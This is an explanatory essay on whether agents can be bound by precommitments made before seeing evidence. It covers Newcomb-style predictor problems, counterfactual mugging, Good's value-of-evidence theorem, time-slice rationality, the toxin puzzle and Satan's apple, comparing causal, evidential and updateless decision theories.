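# Whether agents can be bound by precommitments made before observing evidence

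## How a plan made before the evidence can conflict with the best act after it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) ought to choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the act with the highest total. A precommitment is an act or resolution made now to fix a later choice. People mostly make precommitments against weakness of will, as when a smoker tells friends that this packet is the last. But an agent with no weakness of will can also have reason to make one. In some situations it can see that following a certain plan would be best, and also that breaking the plan will have higher expected utility once some piece of evidence arrives. Philosophers disagree about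 whether the agent, which by then knows more than when it made the plan, still has any reason to follow it.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking some evidence into account. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For example, "carry an umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy, while carrying an umbrella is a single act. The ex ante value of a policy or an act is its expected value under the probabilities the agent held before the evidence, and its ex post value is its expected value under the probabilities the agent holds afterwards.

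Valuing policies before the evidence and valuing acts after it usually lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the morning sky will be grey with probability 0.4. The ex ante value of an umbrella policy is 0.4 times what it yields on a grey morning plus 0.6 times what it yields on a clear one. What the agent does under a grey sky affects only the grey term, not the clear term or the probability of grey. So an agent that waits to see the sky and then does what seems best will still follow the best policy. This reasoning fails if the action assigned to one observation changes the payoff under a different observation, or changes how likely an observation is. Either case requires something in the world to respond to what the agent *would* do.

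### Predictors, and two ways of weighing an act

The thought experiments involve a predictor, an agent or device that accurately forecasts what the chooser would do and acts on that forecast beforehand. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. In the version Neal (2026) describes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the predictor examines a participant and forecasts whether they will take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. If the predictor forecasts that the participant will take only the opaque box, it puts $1,000,000 in that box; otherwise it leaves the box empty. The participant then has ample time to deliberate, but deliberating cannot change what the box contains.

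The two standard theories of choice disagree about this case. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two as expectations that differ by a single operator. With U for utility, A for the act and O for what the agent has observed:

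- EDT: choose the act a that maximises E[U | A = a, O = o]
- CDT: choose the act a that maximises E[U | do(A = a), O = o]

The EDT formula treats the act as evidence. The "do" in the CDT formula stands for an intervention, in which something from outside sets the act to a and its effects follow, while whatever normally leads people to choose a stays unchanged. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) illustrates the difference with a genetic lesion that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smokers will then have more cancer than non-smokers even if smoking is harmless, so smoking is evidence of a higher cancer risk. But forcing everyone to smoke would give nobody the lesion, so a CDT agent who enjoys smoking and knows it is harmless will smoke.

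Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. An EDT agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from taking the opaque box alone and 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 from taking both, so it takes only the opaque box. A CDT agent assigns the same probability to the opaque box being full whichever act it considers, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.

With these prizes, EDT and CDT lead to different choices whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, so 99% accuracy isn't necessary. Neal argues that ordinary statistical patterns in people's behaviour could make a predictor accurate enough for this, contrary to philosophers who dismiss the problem as science fiction. Neal thinks one should take both boxes in such a case. The set-up is even less far-fetched for software because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, another party can copy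 or inspect an AI system's code.

Both formulas contain the term O = o, so CDT and EDT are updateful in their standard forms. An agent following either one chooses using the probabilities it holds after updating on everything it has seen. The term has no effect in Newcomb's problem, because the participant sees nothing informative before choosing, but it matters a great deal when the agent learns something between the plan and the act.

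### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging*, a short post by Nesov (2009), describes a clear case of conflict between plan and act. Omega, the usual name in this literature for a highly accurate and perfectly honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns of this arrangement only after the toss, when Omega explains the rules, reports that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

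Only the tails branch contains a choice, so there are two policies to compare.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $4,950 is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, so paying is a good policy by the prior probabilities. After the agent sees tails, heads has probability zero, so paying has an ex post value of −$100 and refusing has a value of $0. This is a pure case of the first of the two breakdowns described above, because the action assigned to tails determines the payoff under heads, which an agent who has seen tails no longer counts. Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts incorrectly. If Omega predicts correctly with probability r, the paying policy is worth $5,000r − $50 and the refusing policy is worth $5,000(1 − r), so paying is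 better whenever r is above 0.505.

Nesov rules out the usual other reasons to pay. Omega will never come back, so paying cannot gain the agent a reputation or better treatment next time. The payment also changes nothing else in reality. Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic and came up tails in practically all branches, even if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right and every physically possible result happens somewhere. The $10,000 for heads is therefore purely counterfactual, rather than money that a version of the agent is collecting in another branch.

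These stipulations matter because everyday analogues tend to include ordinary reasons for paying. One reader of the post gave the example of a neighbour who, while you are out, spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 draw. The neighbour picks the losing one and would like the $100 back. Another reader agreed at once that you owe it. But you will go on living beside this neighbour and may want such favours in future. The story also doesn't make the winnings depend on whether you would have covered the loss. If the friendship is removed and that condition is added, the intuition that you must pay has much less support.

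### Transparent boxes and the desert road

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's policy has no effect on how the coin lands. The transparent Newcomb problem shows the other kind of conflict, in which the policy changes the probability of making the observation. Here both boxes are transparent, and one holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other if and only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing that box full, would take only that box.

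The problem makes sense only if that rule includes its conditional clause. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* describes an agent who takes both boxes on seeing the million in one of them, but takes only that box on seeing it empty. No predictor could fill the box exactly when this agent takes one box, because filling it makes the agent take both and leaving it empty makes the agent take one. The predictor avoids this contradiction by forecasting what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

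Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent takes both boxes whenever it finds the large one empty, since it gains nothing by leaving $1,000 behind.

| Policy on seeing a full box | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Value before looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the full box | box full: $1,000,000 | box empty: $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | box empty: $1,000 | box full: $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

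Before the agent looks, the policy of taking only one box is worth about $979,000 more than the policy of taking both. If the agent then sees the million, it knows that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) shows that CDT and EDT agents alike take both boxes in this case. The CDT agent also does so when the box is opaque. The EDT agent no longer has a reason to leave the $1,000, because doing so gives it no further evidence about a box whose contents it can already see. Competent predictors foresee this, so such agents nearly always find the box empty.

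An EDT agent expects about $990,000 when the box is opaque and about $11,000 when it is transparent, even though the only difference is that it sees more in the second case. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the agent would pay to be blindfolded.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. In the original version, told in the first person in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. A stranger could drive him home, and the man promises a large reward on arrival. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he knows he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him. Both of them know this, so he spends the night in the desert. In later versions, the traveller is dying of thirst and the payment is $1,000 from a cash machine in town. The driver in Yudkowsky's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* is an expert reader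 of faces who wants to know whether the traveller will pay. Being in town corresponds to the full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000.

Many people who would take both transparent boxes would also pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that intuitions about such cases depend on framing, and they note that the desert story has a moral element, since the driver who goes unpaid has just saved your life. That seems right, and it applies to the intuition in favour of paying too. A reader who feels sure about paying the driver may be responding to gratitude or a promise, but the agent in counterfactual mugging has made no promise and owes Omega nothing.

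### Wanting a commitment, having one, and lacking one

Before Omega has studied them or tossed the coin, CDT and EDT agents both want to be the sort of agent who pays. The CDT agent reasons that committing now will cause Omega to foresee payment, at an expected profit of $4,950. The EDT agent reasons that committing would be strong evidence that Omega will foresee payment. If the commitment determines what they do later, they pay. Without a commitment, they see that the coin landed tails, apply the same formulas with that observation included, and refuse.

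A commitment helps a CDT agent only if it takes effect before the predictor makes its forecast, because after that it cannot affect the forecast. An EDT agent that treats its own commitment as evidence about the forecast will still want to commit after the forecast is made, until it learns how the coin fell. Both agents have to know in advance what situation they will face. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point for EDT, saying that the agent needs both a full understanding of the situation and a chance to precommit before it sees into the boxes.

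Discussions of these cases often fail to separate three questions. Would the agent want to be bound? Can anything bind it? If it never made the plan but would have, given the chance, does that give it any reason to follow the plan now?

There is little dispute that, before seeing the evidence, an agent should want to be someone who would pay. This follows from the expected values calculated beforehand, and people who think the agent should refuse to pay the $100 when asked can consistently accept it. Parfit argues that a purely self-interested theory of rationality tells the man in the desert to make himself trustworthy if he can, even though the same theory counts keeping the promise as irrational once he is home.

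Whether an agent can bind itself to a plan depends partly on its psychology and partly on the tools available. A precommitment is binding if it removes the later choice or makes the agent carry out the plan regardless of what it then prefers. Merely deciding may not be enough. Parfit considers the suggestion that the stranded man could just decide to pay the reward, since deciding would get him home, and answers that a man who knows he will not do something cannot decide to do it. Something has to change him or his incentives, such as a contract that would cost him more than the reward if he defaulted. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has no chance to arrange even that, because it learns of the game only after the coin has landed.

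Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. Parfit describes a case that counts against this inference as a general rule. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe, and will probably kill them all even if he does. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so that threats cannot move him. Taking the drug is rational, but reeling about and begging the robber to go ahead is still irrational, even though it would have been a mistake to avoid getting into that state. So a disposition can be well worth having even when the acts it leads to are irrational.

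This refutes the rule that an act is always rational if the disposition behind it is, but some acts may still inherit their rationality this way. The drugged man isn't following a plan when he raves, whereas an agent who hands Omega $100 would be, and could show the calculation behind it. On the other hand, the man did take the drug. The agent facing Omega made no earlier commitment and hadn't thought about the matter until a minute ago, so any reason it has to pay must come from the merits of a policy it never adopted.

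Counting winnings does not decide the issue either, because the result depends on when the count starts. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends CDT, notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that of two people looking at a full transparent box, the one who takes both boxes leaves richer. He grants that agents disposed to take one box do better in another sense, since they find full boxes more often, and that an engineer choosing a decision rule for a machine would care about this. The first count starts after the agent sees the box (ex post), and the second starts before (ex ante). Anyone who insists that one of them is the true measure of success has already taken a side.

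The main positions differ mostly on this last question, whether a plan the agent never made has any authority over it. One view is that it has none, and that the agent should act on its present evidence and aims. Others hold that the agent should have found a way to bind itself beforehand, but that if it didn't, there is no longer a case for paying. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent follows whichever policy ranks highest under its prior, even if it had never thought of that policy before, so it gives Omega the $100.

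## The view that only present evidence and present aims count

An updateful agent chooses based on what it now knows, so it keeps its $100 when Omega asks for it after the coin lands tails. People reason this way about nearly everything, and a theorem in decision theory explains why this is usually right.

### Why free evidence is worth having

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. "Free" means that looking uses up no money, time or opportunity. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

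The proof, which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out in a few lines, compares choosing now with looking first. Let K range over the possible states of the world, A over the available acts and e over the possible results of looking, and let U(A, K) be the utility of act A in state K. An agent that chooses now gets the largest value of Σ_K P(K) U(A, K) that any one act offers. For each state, the probabilities P(e | K) add up to 1 across the results, so the agent can insert them without changing the total. If the agent looks first, it sees some result e, revises its probability for each state to P(K) P(e | K) / P(e), and picks the best act by those revised probabilities. Averaging over the results multiplies each term by P(e), which cancels the denominator. This gives:

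- Choosing now: max_A Σ_e Σ_K P(K) P(e | K) U(A, K)
- Looking first: Σ_e max_A Σ_K P(K) P(e | K) U(A, K)

The two lines differ only in the order of "max" and the sum over results. In the first, the agent picks one act for all results. In the second, it picks the best act for each result, which can't be worse, because it could pick the same act every time. Looking is strictly better unless a single act is best whatever the agent sees.

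In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with an even-money $1 bet on a horse, Red Rum. Suppose the agent thinks Red Rum has a 60% chance of winning. Betting now has an expected value of 0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.20, and not betting is worth nothing. A tipster offers a free forecast, and the agent's probabilities are as follows.

| Forecast | Probability of this forecast | Probability that Red Rum then wins | Value of betting | Best act |
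|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.5 | 0.9 | +$0.80 | Bet |
| Loss | 0.5 | 0.3 | −$0.40 | Don't bet |

Listening to the tip before betting is worth 0.5 × $0.80 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.40, twice as much as betting without it. The tip may still mislead the agent, since the theorem concerns only what the agent should expect beforehand.

Judging by its prior, an agent already wants its later self to use the updated probabilities, so it doesn't need to bind itself to a plan in advance. This strongly supports the updateful view.

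### When a predictor responds to how the agent would use the evidence

According to Skyrms, the proof requires that the agent expect to update correctly and then choose the best act. It also requires that making the observation not change the relevant facts, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would.

The proof fails when a predictor is involved because it has the agent choose an act for each result separately. That step is valid only if the probability of each result, and the payoffs under it, do not depend on what the agent would do under any result. With the transparent boxes, taking both adds $1,000 to the payoff in the "full" term, but being disposed to do so lowers the weight on that term from 0.99 to 0.01. In counterfactual mugging, refusing improves the "tails" term by $100 but eliminates the $10,000 in the "heads" term.

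Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for CDT but fails for EDT, whose followers would decline a free look into Newcomb's opaque box. CDT has exceptions too. In one case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a predictor puts $1 in a black box if it expects you to check the weather, or $2 in a white box if it expects you not to, and leaves the other box empty. You think the two predictions equally likely. If you don't check, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do check, the act of checking makes you confident that the predictor expected it, so you take the black box, which is worth only $0.50 by your earlier probabilities. A CDT agent therefore chooses not to check the weather, even though checking is free.

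According to Wheeler, the standard Bayesian answer to such cases is that learning carries a hidden loss. It is fair to count a loss, but in the case of the transparent boxes the loss comes from having a later self who will act on what it sees. An agent that could look and still take one box would lose nothing by looking.

Ahmed and Salow's proposed replacement for the theorem makes this easier to see. They say a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. This means choosing from all the policies that link answers to acts, including those that prescribe the same act whatever the answer. The agent can get the best such policy by looking before it chooses, but only if its later self will carry that policy out.

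Good's theorem can't justify refusing to pay Omega. It is an ex ante argument for acting on new evidence, based on the fact that doing so maximizes expected utility under the prior. In counterfactual mugging, paying maximizes expected utility under the prior, so anyone who refuses needs some other reason to prefer the later probabilities.

### Planning around one's later self

An updateful agent can plan by sophisticated choice. This means predicting what its later self will want to do, treating that as fixed, and choosing the best course available. The agent works backwards from the last choice to the first.

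Suppose Omega explains counterfactual mugging before tossing the coin. A naive planner sees that paying is worth $4,950 and plans to pay, then sees tails and refuses. Economists and philosophers call it dynamic inconsistency when an agent drops a plan although nothing unforeseen has happened. A sophisticated planner first predicts that it will refuse the request for $100, then infers that Omega will predict the same and concludes that the game is worth $0 to it. It never plans to pay, so it breaks no plan when it refuses. It will pay any price below $4,950 for a device that would force it to pay Omega.

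The sophisticated agent is thus dynamically consistent and still refuses. Consistency between plan and act is a weak requirement, because an agent can meet it by planning only what it expects to do, as well as by carrying out plans it would otherwise abandon.

An agent that ends up with $0 when it could have followed a plan worth $4,950 may seem to be at fault. Ahmed and Salow report a reply that philosophers have given in a related debate about risk, which is that the better plan was never really available because the agent knew it would not carry it out. This is odd in one way, because only the agent itself prevents the plan from being carried out. Similarly, a professor might turn down an invitation to write a chapter because he knows he would never write it. We may accept that he should decline and still think less of him. But the professor's later self is weak-willed and would agree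 that it ought to be writing. The agent facing Omega refuses on reflection and makes no mistake about its situation, so if it is at fault, the fault isn't weakness of will.

### Time-slice rationality

The philosopher Brian Hedden offers a deeper reason for treating one's later self as a separate party. He argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, for purposes of rationality, the relation between one person at two times is no different in kind from the relation between two people. He breaks this into two claims. The first, Synchronicity, is that the attitudes you ought to have at a time don't directly depend on the attitudes you have at other times. The second, Impartiality, is that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

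The obvious objection is that people who keep changing their minds seem irrational. Hedden imagines a physicist, Frank, who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day without learning anything new, and compares him with a conference hall full of physicists who disagree. Hedden argues that Frank looks foolish and the other physicists don't because they have different evidence from one another, while Frank's stays the same. On his view, the same evidence supports the same beliefs, whether for one person at two times or for two people at once, so we don't need a special rule about agreeing with yourself.

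Hedden's main argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a teletransporter destroys a woman's body in New York and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers dispute whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman. But we need to know only the Los Angeles duplicate's evidence to work out what that duplicate ought to believe. Hedden concludes that rules of rationality shouldn't mention identity over time. He therefore rejects the usual rule for updating, because it ties new probabilities to the same person's old ones, and replaces it with a rule about what one's present evidence supports.

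That paper is about belief, but Hedden extends the approach to action. On his view, no basic norm of rationality links an agent's choices at different times. Ahmed and Salow compare the result to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose rationally and both end up worse off than they could have been. The successive selves of one person can do the same, and there is no further agent, extended through time, to accuse of irrationality.

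Hedden's critics look for at least one norm that spans time. In *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017), Snedegar proposes a requirement to fill in the details of partial plans. Someone who intends to go to Paris in June, for example, ought at some point to settle how to get there. Hedden considers a similar challenge, about extended processes such as reasoning, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016). He allows that such processes may have norms, so long as these derive from norms that apply at single moments. Doody, in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain away the intuition that some norms span time. If you pay a nickel to swap your banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back, you look foolish. Doody suggests that this is because we want to tell flattering stories about ourselves, and you missed a chance to hide something unflattering.

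DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* applies time-slice rationality to the transparent boxes. On this view, the self who plans and the self who sees the money are two decision-makers with largely the same values but different evidence. If the first can bind the second to take one box, it should. But the first self's intention that the second take one box does not bind the second, just as endorsing a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it.

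An obvious objection is that people often get their later selves to do unwelcome things. DiGiovanni replies that in such everyday cases the later self usually has some motive of its own. Someone who has worked up the will to go to the gym finds it easier to exercise than to turn back, and someone who has promised to keep a secret has a conscience. The person looking at two open boxes has no comparable motive to keep the earlier commitment.

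Time-slice rationality undermines the idea that an agent must do something *because* it planned to, but it doesn't by itself rule out paying Omega. An agent that never made a plan can pay without deferring to its past, because it now judges that policy best by a certain set of probabilities. A rule for choosing this way would apply at a single moment, as Hedden requires. Excluding that rule takes a further premise, that a choice succeeds or fails by the chooser's present evidence. DiGiovanni adopts this premise because he sees no independent reason to define winning from any perspective other than the agent's own. The argument against paying depends mostly on that premise, which the teletransporter case doesn't establish.

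### The toxin puzzle

DiGiovanni's claim that intending isn't binding raises the question of whether a clear-sighted agent can even form the intention. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, isolates this question with a hypothetical case. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, and you may change your mind once you have been paid. Kavka excludes tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

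Nearly anyone would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink it, and it seems that you can't sincerely intend to do something you expect not to do. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele describes the oddity as having an excellent reason to intend an act and no reason to do it. Kavka concludes that intentions depend on reasons for acting, and that a prize for having the intention is the wrong kind of reason.

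The puzzle doesn't need a perfect mind-reader. Wapner (2024) works through it with a fallible lie detector, putting the accuracy of present methods at 70–80%. At 75% accuracy, someone who truthfully reports the intention expects $750,000, and someone who falsely claims to have it expects $250,000. The $500,000 difference is a reason to form the intention, but it doesn't make forming it any easier.

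Parfit's stranded driver is in this predicament because he can't decide to pay a reward that he knows he won't pay. Similarly, a sophisticated agent is unable, rather than unwilling, to adopt the profitable plan without outside help, because it expects that it wouldn't carry the plan out.

### Whether a plan can create a reason

The argument depends on your having no reason to drink tomorrow. The philosopher David Gauthier denied this. He held that tomorrow you should choose the action that makes your life go as well as possible among those compatible with the commitment you made. Leaving the vial alone would break that commitment, so it is rational to drink. Since you can foresee this tonight, you can form the intention and win the million, though drinking will make you ill. Edward McClennen defended a related idea, resolute choice, on which an agent carries out a plan because it adopted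 that plan, even if it would now choose differently without it. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both for the link they draw between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it.

Gauthier's and Kavka's positions are both coherent. Someone who regards commitments as binding will expect to drink and so can commit to drinking, whereas someone who doesn't will expect to abstain and so can't. The million dollars gives the second person a reason to start regarding commitments as binding, but a good reason to acquire a disposition need not be a good reason for the acts that follow from it, as the case of Parfit's robber showed.

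Michael Bratman gives plans a more modest authority. People have little time to think and must coordinate with others and with themselves, so he thinks they do well to settle a question once and not reopen it without cause. *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* (Ferrero 2010) likewise holds that an agent who acts on an earlier decision remains in rational control. The decision seems to have authority over what the agent does, rather than working like a mechanism that seizes control. Long projects such as writing a book or raising a child seem to depend on this authority. Bratman nonetheless thinks that the agent in the toxin puzzle shouldn't drink the toxin.

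These arguments give little support for paying Omega. The reasons for leaving a plan alone are weakest when the later self has learned something decisive and can reconsider in a few seconds. Gauthier's approach may not support paying either. He came to hold that a plan remains binding only if carrying it out leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Drinking the toxin passes this test, since a sick millionaire is better off than a healthy person who never formed the intention. So does paying the driver who saved your life. But if the coin lands tails, an agent who pays Omega is $100 worse off than one who never planned to pay.

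### Caring only about the real world

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposed that people commit now to rewarding certain AI systems in the far future. In the comments, Wei Dai doubted that anything done today could bind people in the far future, and compared the commitment to a child's vow to spend any adult fortune on comic books and action figures. Anthony DiGiovanni agreed, and asked how this fitted with Dai's support for updateless decision theory. Dai answered that he no longer fully endorsed the theory, though he still preferred it to any other specific one. If his future self followed it, he said, that would be because his future self thought it right, not because of an earlier commitment.

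Neither of them thinks that a past resolution has authority merely because someone made it. They disagree about whether possibilities that the agent has ruled out should still count. DiGiovanni says he intrinsically cares only about the real world. He thinks the usual argument for acting as though one also cared about nonexistent worlds rests on norms that link an agent's choices over time, and he finds no independent motivation for those norms.

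Dai finds this position puzzling. If only one world is real and the agent cares only about that world, its later self knows more about which world that is and so is strictly better placed to choose. He doesn't see why a sound decision theory would ever make the earlier self want to overrule the later one. He could understand the wish in someone who believed that all possible worlds exist but who, as they learned more, cared only about the ones they might still be in, since their earlier and later selves would then have different values. But he thinks that would be a strange way to be altruistic.

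DiGiovanni replies that the two selves face different incentives because they know different things, and he sees nothing counterintuitive in that. He compares them to Parfit's hitchhiker, who faces different incentives in the desert and later at the cash machine.

DiGiovanni seems to be right on this point. Dai's presumption in favour of the better-informed self is sound wherever the conditions of Good's theorem hold, but it can fail even without a predictor. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with 60 possible positions, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand points to 52, a glance leaves 51, 52 and 53 open. Two of those are odd, so the observer buys a bet on "odd" and loses. The same happens at every position, with "odd" and "even" swapped when the hand points to an odd number. Someone who knows this beforehand has good reason to stop their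 later self from betting, even though that self will have seen more.

With Omega or the driver, the earlier self need not expect the later one to make a mistake. It wants to change what the predictor does, and it can do so only through how the later self acts. An agent who cares only about the real world can still want this. Before the toss, the coin could still land heads in the real world, so a commitment to pay raises the agent's expected winnings there.

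DiGiovanni's case is weaker where it relies on analogy. Some philosophers ask why a traveller who would gladly rig up a bomb to force himself to pay shouldn't just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni answers with a variation in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in town, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She plainly has no reason to. But in this story, the driver's decision to rescue you didn't depend on predicting that she would burn the money. If it had, her refusal would be less obviously right, and people would probably judge it according to the views they already hold about the hitchhiker.

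DiGiovanni concedes that it might be reasonable to convince yourself beforehand that updateless choice is rational. He denies that this benefit extends to someone who never had an earlier self in a position to gain from the conviction. In comments on DiGiovanni (2023), *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a reader called interstice objected that even an agent with no warning of Omega's game would have had an incentive to make a general commitment to pay in such situations. DiGiovanni replied that he had in mind an agent that had no opportunity to commit and simply finds itself being asked to pay.

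## The view that rational agents need a way to bind themselves

An updateful agent that knows Omega's game is coming would buy a device that forced it to pay. Perhaps nothing is wrong with how this agent chooses, and it only lacks a way to bind itself. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) supports this view with a case that doesn't involve a predictor.

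### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. She likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she must leave the Garden of Eden. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) adds numbers to the story. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. The value to Eve of eating a piece equals the fraction of the apple it contains, and the value of leaving Eden is −10. Satan makes his second offer 30 seconds after the first and halves the wait each time after that, so he makes all the offers within a minute.

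Taking the first piece adds 1/2 whatever Eve does about the others. If she takes only finitely many others, one more won't make her leave the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway, so she still gains by taking the first. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing everything would have been worth 0, and stopping after ten pieces 1,023/1,024.

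Arntzenius and colleagues first suppose that Eve must choose her whole list of pieces at once. Satan's argument then fails. If there were finitely many lists, one would be best, and it would include every piece that improves any list it is added to. But there are infinitely many lists, so there need not be a best one, and Eve should just pick a good one, such as the first million pieces.

When Eve decides piece by piece, what she should do depends on how each choice affects later ones. If taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse. But if she is sure that no choice influences any later choice, CDT requires her to take every piece. Announcing that she will stop after a million doesn't help, because she will still gain by taking the next one. Arntzenius and colleagues try to make this easier to accept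 by imagining that infinitely many advisers decide for Eve. Each sits in a separate cubicle, decides about one piece, and cares only about her. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others say, so he recommends taking piece 37. The others reason the same way, so Eve takes every piece and loses the Garden.

An EDT adviser who thinks the others are like him could treat his own refusal as evidence that they refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues, who accept CDT, don't count such evidence as a reason to refuse. An EDT Eve does badly only if she believes that each choice is no evidence about the others. That is hard to believe if she makes every choice by the same reasoning, so the case is a bigger problem for CDT than for EDT.

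Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens to distort what he wanted. Eve's wants never change and she never reasons badly, yet she needs a similar way to bind herself. Arntzenius and colleagues draw the fairly modest conclusion that a rational person should welcome the ability to bind themselves, but that lacking it is no defect of rationality, so Eve is blameless and unlucky. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, attributes to them the stronger claim that ideally rational agents need this ability, which implies that Eve falls short of an ideal. Schwarz has some sympathy with this stronger claim.

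*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* makes the related point that someone in Eve's position is open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good but together lose money. Philosophers usually associate money pumps with incoherent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but Eve's preferences have no obvious flaw. The story has little direct practical use, since nobody will make infinitely many choices in a few minutes. But it shows that an agent can need to bind itself even when there is no predictor and no weakness of will.

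### Ropes, fines, reputations, rewrites and resolutions

Meacham distinguishes two meanings of "being able to bind oneself". The agent might have extra acts available, each leading straight to the outcome of some plan. Or it might have extra willpower, so that it reliably carries out whatever it plans. He argues that Arntzenius and colleagues need the first meaning. An agent that always follows standard decision theory gains nothing from willpower, because carrying out a plan that later conflicts with the theory would mean no longer following it.

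In practice people bind themselves in several ways. Some methods, such as ropes, remove an option. A participant in Newcomb's problem could do the same by hiring a guard to keep her away from the transparent box. A penalty leaves the option in place but makes it unattractive, as a $2,000 fine for taking both boxes would, since the transparent box adds only $1,000. Reputation is a penalty that other people impose later. It works only if they find out what the agent did and the agent will need their goodwill, which is why Nesov stipulated that Omega never returns. Self-modification changes the agent rather than the options. An AI system might edit its own code, and a person might try to acquire a habit or a conscience.

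A resolution alone changes none of these things, and whether it is enough depends on the temptation to break it. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. An intention formed at the start may be all he needs if it makes him likely to keep saying "1", and he would be irrational not to form it if he could. Eve's position is worse because she has a reason to break her resolution at every step.

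Eve's binding would also have to be nearly perfect. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that if she has even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she will take infinitely many with probability 1. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a resolve that holds 99 times in 100 will usually earn the million if the predictor goes by what the agent will probably do.

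### A bound agent executes a plan

While teaching Newcomb's problem, Schwarz noticed that few of the students who would take one box were using evidential decision theory (EDT). Many agreed that their argument also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, a case where EDT recommends taking both. They thought that committing to take one box would make the predictor likely to put the million in it.

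Schwarz accepts this for someone who knows about the game before the prediction and can commit. But he describes commitment as turning one's future self into an automaton. The agent then takes one box without deciding to, because it is blindly executing a plan. On his view, no one can rationally decide to take one box, though a rational agent may end up taking one. This lets a defender of CDT collect the million without changing the theory. The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* similarly proposes treating the pull towards such plans as outside decision theory, roughly a matter of cooperating with one's past self.

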